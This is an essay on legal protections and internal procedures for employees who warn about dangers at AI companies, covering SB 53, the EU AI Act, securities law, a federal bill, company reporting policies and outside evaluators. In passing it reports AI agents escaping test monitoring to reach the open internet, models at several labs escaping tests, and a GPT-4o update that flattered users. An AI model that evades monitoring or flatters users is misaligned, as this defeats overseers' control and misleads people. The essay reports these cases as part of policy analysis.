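Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected contractors, board members and any employee. The San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers narrowed the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before it passed. The change excluded many people well placed to notice a problem, since AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said the final version covered only certain people and certain threats.

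Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a non-profit that sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if the law protected more people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, which also wanted to keep their trade secrets. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, called it "a very bold new step" because it covers dangerous practices that may be legal. The newspaper replied that federal laws for aviation, railways and cars already cover such practices, and that they cover contractors as well. It could not establish who had asked for the changes. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and the legislature withheld any direct communications with his office.

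SB 53 lets a covered employee report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. The newspaper's criticism goes too far on this point, because its table comparing several laws lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. Most of the "critical safety incidents" in SB 53 require actual harm, but that list determines which jobs are covered, not what employees may report.

Other critics thought the bill protected employees too much. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post published before it passed, warned of a "layoff shield", in which anyone facing dismissal could file a weak claim and have a judge block the dismissal for months. The standard for such an order is low, since the employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation has occurred. But she must show signs of retaliation, not just of a dangerous model, and the company may still dismiss her for unrelated conduct.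 The post also predicted that companies would write their regular reports to directors to protect themselves, because the reports could become evidence in lawsuits. That is plausible, but directors will also find a written warning harder to ignore.

The state's penalty for retaliation is small. California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as "large", takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat to the company.

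### The European Union

The European Union has made more of these dangers illegal, so employees have more to report. Under its AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. A later law postponed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. That law did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

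Also on 2 August, the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover reports of breaches of the AI Act. Until then, people who reported a breach had to rely mainly on confidentiality, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The directive protects employees, contractors and suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. If a company punishes someone after a report, it has to prove that the report was not the reason.

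The European Union also defines a breach broadly, including legal acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of its rules. This could help an employee whose company follows the wording of the AI Act but avoids the work it was meant to require.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, has an online whistleblowing tool for people with a professional connection to a developer. They can send documents, answer questions and follow their report's progress without revealing who they are. The office aims to tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done. Its separate complaints tool requires identification and does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

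If the engineer works in Paris, she may therefore be protected when she tells the AI Office about the poor monitoring. But the model is still being tested, and the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although developers of the most advanced models must also assess risks that arise from development. To be protected, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that she was reporting a breach, and a lawyer might be unable to say whether she had them.

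Europe protects her more than California does if she then speaks to the journalist. The directive covers public disclosure if she has already reported the breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe the danger to the public is imminent. She may reveal trade secrets if doing so is necessary to expose the breach and she meets the directive's other conditions.

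But most of the leading developers' staff work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but the directive will probably not stop an American company from dismissing her. AIWI instead advises American insiders to consult a lawyer about protection under US securities law.

### Securities law and listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids companies from stopping people who want to tell it about possible breaches of securities law. Its Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, bans even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent such reports. The rule also applies to private companies, such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that paid $225,000 in 2023 because its exit agreements made staff give up any reward for reporting to the SEC.

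The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI whistleblowers had sent the SEC a similar complaint. They alleged that staff agreements required people to waive their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The company's exit release let people inform government agencies, so the complaint may have concerned other documents. The SEC does not seem to have announced a penalty.

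The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of publicly traded companies. It has covered Google's and Meta's American employees for years, and Anthropic's since the company listed in November 2026. They may report suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If the company retaliates, they can claim their job back, lost pay with interest and other damages.

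The engineer can safely report poor monitoring to the SEC if her company has told investors that it monitors all its models during tests, and she reasonably believes that this is false and would matter to them. Poor monitoring alone is not securities fraud. A listed company has to publish far more about its risks and controls than a private one, so its employees have more statements to check against what they see at work.

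Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect her conversation with the journalist. In 2011 a federal appeals court whose area includes California ruled against two Boeing auditors who lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper. The court held that the Act protects only reports to the recipients it lists, which do not include the press.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of the following, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026):

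- a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology
- a breach of federal law in developing or using AI
- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger that AI may pose to the public.

The danger must be "substantial and specific". Judges applied those words to a government employee in the case of Teresa Chambers, who ran the US Park Police. In 2003 she told The Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe, and the government dismissed her the following year. The judges considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2011 a federal employment board ordered the government to reinstate her.

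By the same test, the engineer would do better to report that agents had already reached the open internet than that monitoring "seems inadequate", and she would not have to predict 51 casualties. If she had warned executives first and they had replied only with the release schedule, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did in 2026, she could also argue that they had failed to respond appropriately. The bill would then protect her report to a federal regulator. It would not protect her conversation with the journalist, because it covers only disclosures to officials, Congress and people inside the company. Chambers could talk to a newspaper because the law for federal employees is broader.

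Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages. The bill would also stop companies from enforcing forced-arbitration clauses, in which employees agree in advance to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration is often confidential, so colleagues and regulators may never learn what the dispute was about. Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 leaves such clauses in place.

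The bill was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. A draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

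A federal law would also make protection less dependent on the states. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws, the San Francisco Public Press reported. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Do these laws make people speak?

Whistleblower laws mostly help people after a company has punished them, and often not even then. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the first three years of claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won only 3.6% of the cases decided by government investigators and 6.5% of those decided by administrative judges. Some of those claims were probably weak, and others fell outside the law or came too late. In 2024 the Supreme Court made such cases easier to win by ruling that employees don't have to prove their employer meant to retaliate.

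A legal victory may also come too late to help. A foreign engineer on an H-1B work visa who loses her job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country, but a lawsuit can last for years. A court can order back pay, but it cannot make other companies want to hire her. Margaret Mitchell, who lost her job at Google, later said she had been terrified that she would never work in technology again.

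These laws would therefore do more good by discouraging retaliation than by compensating for it. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that her company would dismiss her, which would cost her $2 million. Her expected loss is $600,000. A one-in-four chance of recovering everything in court would reduce this to $450,000, before legal costs. If the law instead deterred the company enough to halve the risk of dismissal, her expected loss would fall to $300,000 without her having to go to court.

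Research on other industries suggests that protection alone has a modest effect. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees did not expose a larger share after Sarbanes-Oxley than before it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The paper attributes much of this gap to money. People who reveal that a company has cheated the government can receive part of what it repays, and the government pays for much of American health care. False bills may also be easier for health workers to recognise than false accounts are for other employees.

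The SEC's experience also suggests that rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. It pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and tips rose from about 3,000 in 2012 to more than 12,000 in 2022, though growing awareness of the programme probably explains part of that increase. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers rewards. Rewarding AI warnings would be difficult because rewards usually come out of fines, and a warning may concern a company that has broken no law.

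The most relevant study, *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021) by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, found that employees complained more to the federal workplace-safety regulator when their states raised unemployment benefits, because losing a job had become less costly. The extra benefits would matter little to an AI engineer with millions of dollars in shares, but money to cover her salary and legal fees during a dispute might also make her more willing to complain.

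From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports that covered employees have made. These will be the first official figures of this kind on AI. A low number would not necessarily mean that there were few problems, just as the hospital units that recorded few medication errors had not necessarily made few.

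## Which procedures let a warning surface in time?

A company that wants to hear about a danger before a launch has to settle in advance how people can raise it, who must answer and by when. It also needs a way to decide which warnings justify a delay, because delays cost money and some warnings are wrong.

### When is a delay worth its cost?

A company should hold a launch if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

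where *p* is the chance that the warning is right, *r* is the share of the loss that a hold would prevent, *L* is the loss if the warning is right and the company launches anyway, and *C* is the cost of the delay.

Suppose an engineer warns that a new model may leak customers' files. Her managers think there is a 5% chance that she is right, that a leak would do $500 million of harm, and that a two-week hold would let them prevent 40% of that harm. Holding the launch would prevent an expected loss of $10 million (0.05 × 0.4 × $500 million). If each week of delay costs $3 million in sales, the hold costs $6 million, so the company should wait.

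Now suppose the company has already announced the launch date, booked advertising and promised the model to customers who can claim compensation if it is late. This adds $8 million to the cost of a delay, raising *C* to $14 million. The lowest probability at which a hold pays for itself is *C* divided by *r* × *L*, which has risen from 3% to 7%. The company should therefore launch despite a 5% risk that would have justified waiting before the announcement, although the model is as dangerous as it was then. A company can avoid much of this increase by announcing the date after the tests.

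Managers can also check the warning before deciding. If a two-day check costs $1 million and reliably shows whether the engineer is right, the company pays for the $14 million hold only 5% of the time. It then spends an expected $1.7 million to prevent the same expected loss of $10 million. The check is worthwhile even with a fixed date, as long as she speaks up at least two days before it.

The value of *r* is higher for a launch the company cannot undo, such as releasing a model for download, than for one like the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI reversed in about a day.

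Managers may also count only the part of *L* that their own company would pay. If customers bear $400 million of the harm from the leak, the company's expected saving falls to $2 million, and even the cheaper hold no longer seems worth its cost. OpenAI's directors have a legal reason to think more broadly. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, they required its directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This should take much of the lost profit out of *C*, but it helps only if the warning reaches the board.

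The formula works badly when *L* is human extinction, because almost any *p* then seems to justify waiting forever. In that case, *r* matters most. A two-week hold on one model may do little to reduce the danger, unless the company uses the time to fix something.

### Getting people to disagree

One common way to get warnings voiced is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever he really thinks. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared such advocates with sincere dissenters. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who had listened to a devil's advocate thought up more arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had now heard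 the other side.

A devil's advocate can still be better than no opposition. Charles Schwenk combined earlier experiments in a 1990 review and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. A launch committee should therefore invite the researcher who opposes the launch, if there is one, before asking a supporter to argue against it.

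The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a pre-mortem, in which the leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, then they take turns reading their answers aloud. Because the task is to find faults, someone who names a danger is cooperating instead of making trouble.

*Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. Whether they imagined it in the past or the future made little difference. Klein cited the paper in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but the researchers had counted the reasons without checking whether they were correct. Telling a team that its launch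 has definitely failed should therefore produce a longer list of dangers, but nobody has shown that the list is 30% more accurate.

Klein later tested the pre-mortem with Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins. They asked 178 people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic, and found that a pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it, such as listing pros and cons. That is useful if a team is overconfident, as teams near a launch often are, but the experiment did not show that the plans got better.

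Collecting written judgements before a discussion is simpler and has good support. When Solomon Asch let students write down their answers instead of saying them aloud, they went along with the group's mistakes much less often. Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq compared 60 groups of seven people in 1974 and found that groups whose members first wrote down ideas alone produced many more ideas than groups that only talked.

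Suppose three managers write down the chance of a serious accident, and their answers are 1%, 2% and 20%. The average is about 8%, but it is more useful to ask the third manager what she knows. If the head of product had spoken first and said "about 1%", the third manager might have said 3%, and nobody would have asked. Written answers also help when each person knows about a different part of the problem, especially if the form asks for a fact that the others may not know.

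### How pilots report near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked pilots to report mistakes, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives about 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total.

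A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out some other way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA staff read each report, remove identifying details, and add many reports to a public database. They also send alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them.

Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. The reports also cannot be used to measure how common a mistake is, because pilots choose what to report. Still, the volume of reports shows that professionals will admit errors in large numbers if the recipients cannot punish them.

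AI companies could use a reporting system similar to NASA's. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all had models escape from tests, and a report from one company in May might have helped another in July. But removing the author's name from a report would do little to hide who wrote it, because a dozen people may work on a particular AI test, whereas hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States. Companies would also worry about trade secrets. And they would still need internal channels, because NASA's system is better at finding recurring dangers than at stopping a launch tomorrow.

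### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI lets all staff and contractors report any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm, even if nobody has broken a rule. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took effect in January, includes gaps in launch processes and weaknesses in monitoring among its examples. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face raised that sort of concern.

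OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team openly or through an anonymous Integrity Line, which lets the team question the person reporting without learning their identity. Compliance then consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The process is weak because Compliance only has to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI writes that it is "not considered a formal investigation". If the two employees had used it, Compliance could have found that the executives knew about the monitoring gap and had decided to keep to the schedule, and then closed the case without anyone answering the warning.

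OpenAI sets no deadline for responding to safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30, but those targets are in the section on misconduct. Someone who raises a safety concern hears back only when the review is over, which could be after the launch.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is more favourable. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leaders its criticisms of the previous version. It found that the company had at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, and called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. But it found no right of appeal, no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and no plan to report how well the system works. OpenAI may also have removed a useful protection. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbade staff to try to identify anyone who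 had used the Integrity Line anonymously. In the main text of the new version, OpenAI promises to respect anonymity but does not repeat that ban.

Anthropic's policy, published in December 2025, is narrower and covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework for catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern Kaplan. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, staff can raise other safety concerns in a general forum, and there is an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's products.

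If Anthropic replaces a promise with a goal, missing the goal may no longer be a breach that staff can report. However, AIWI notes that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the reporting policies of nine companies on 29 points, each scored from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The other five each averaged 1.0 or less. Every company got zero for measuring whether its reporting system works, for example by tracking retaliation or the satisfaction of people who made reports.

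The small differences among the top scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI describes this in its policy. Full marks would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. Google has not published a full policy, so its score depends heavily on survey answers that outsiders cannot check.

| Company | Who receives a safety concern | Can it be anonymous? | Must someone answer before launch? | Do outsiders see the result? |
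|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers or Compliance | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of the scaling policy | Yes | No published deadline | Not regularly; it once shared some figures on use |
| Google DeepMind | Several internal channels | Yes, by its own account | No published deadline | No |
| Meta | Chief AI officer and others, under rules still in preparation in mid-2026 | Planned | No published deadline | No |

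Companies changed some of their answers between the two surveys. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no specific timelines for investigations, and in 2026 it reported the deadlines it now sets for misconduct investigations. xAI answered in 2025 that its policy covered breaches of the law, but it did not list safety concerns that involve no broken rule. It did not answer in 2026.

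A good policy is also weak evidence of how a company treats its critics. The Future of Life Institute thought Meta's policies were reasonable, but pointed out that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks the agreement.

### Reviews before the point of commitment

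Reporting channels depend on someone deciding to speak up. A company can also require a review before each expensive or irreversible step, so that the people running the project have to show that it is safe.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff began using a model widely. By November OpenAI required a safety review before internal use. But the institute had also recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

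Some researchers want companies to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews from public launches to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. No frontier developer seems to have published a rule that a training run must stop until someone has written one.

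A safety case can also be written as a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved. Someone with no stake in whether an aircraft flies should also check its safety case.

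### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter. If a model passed certain capability thresholds, the company had to have stronger safeguards before launching it or training more capable ones. An employee who could show that a model had passed a threshold did not need to persuade anyone that a delay was worth the money.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers accused them of moving the goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

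Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments had done less than it had hoped. And some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models, such as protection against the best state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

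The first reason is the strongest, because a promise to stop at a line is worth less if nobody can tell where the line is, and the promise gives managers a reason to interpret unclear results as a pass. However, Anthropic had handled unclear results by adding the safeguards anyway, so the old rule did some good. Katja Grace's case for writing rules before anyone is nervous also depends on companies keeping those rules when a model gets close to the line. Anthropic wrote that it was changing the policy before it reached the higher levels, which is more honest than breaking the policy but has a similar effect on an employee who was relying on it.

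Outside reviewers may replace some of what Anthropic gave up. Anthropic must now let independent experts publicly review its risk reports in some circumstances, although it said in February that its current models did not yet require this. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its board, has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers.

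### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Staff may talk to them almost as freely as to colleagues who work on the same risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of outside evaluator:

- At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
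- Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval.
- METR, alone at the top, also has access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic cannot block METR's reports. It can redact information in a few categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. This arrangement gives a worried employee a new way to bypass her manager and reach people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch.

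Anthropic generally doesn't give evaluators details of its models' design, because those who also work with other companies might leak them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. An employee worried about a dangerous design may therefore need the company's permission to explain the problem. METR can publish a warning, but the published terms don't give it the power to stop a launch.

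Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He sells security services, but he is right that six people will have to choose what to read. They will find more if employees tell them where to look.

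OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

| Check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's review before internal use | Company rule; outsiders cannot confirm how it works |
| Google DeepMind's safety cases for some internal uses | In its framework, for models that reach certain thresholds |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | In force since October |
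| Outside evaluators inside OpenAI | Promised |
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | Required in some circumstances, or if the trust asks |
| Anthropic's promise to pause on its own | Withdrawn in February |

### Can a formal channel bury a warning?

A company can use a reporting channel to acknowledge complaints and then ignore them. An employee fills in a form, the compliance team thanks her, and the launch goes ahead. She may also be less likely to go to a regulator while she waits for a response.

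An employee who reports a concern internally may even be taking a greater risk than if she had gone outside the company. According to Securities and Exchange Commission figures cited by AIWI, 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. But about 75% of successful whistleblowers had also started internally, so most retaliation would follow internal reports even if they were no more dangerous. The two figures come from different groups of people and cannot show how much extra risk there is, if any. Either way, AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern is sensible.

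Requiring an answer makes it harder to bury a warning, but the deadline has to be short enough for the answer to affect the decision. American diplomats can object to policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel, and the department normally aims to reply within 30 to 60 working days. On 13 July 2021, about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Kabul fell on 15 August, 23 working days later. The warning had reached the secretary of state, who read it, but a reply at the usual speed would have come too late.

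An AI company could require a written answer to each serious concern before it commits to a launch, rather than by a fixed date. Someone who does not manage the launch schedule would write the answer and say what evidence would change it. The company could then publish how many concerns it received, how many it answered in time and how many changed a decision, without revealing any trade secrets.

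### Should every objector have a veto?

If any employee could stop a launch, few models would come out. Suppose 50 people review a safe model and each has a 2% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that at least one objects is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Requiring two objections would cut this to 26%, but then an employee who knows something the others don't couldn't stop the launch alone.

Giving staff a right to an answer slows a company far less than giving them a veto. If staff raise 100 concerns a year, holding up a launch for two weeks over each one adds up to almost four years of delay, while spending two days answering each one takes 200 days of work, or roughly one full-time job.

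Toyota has used a similar compromise in its factories for decades. Any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call a team leader. The assembly line keeps moving while they look at the problem, and stops only if they have not solved it by the time the car reaches a fixed point.
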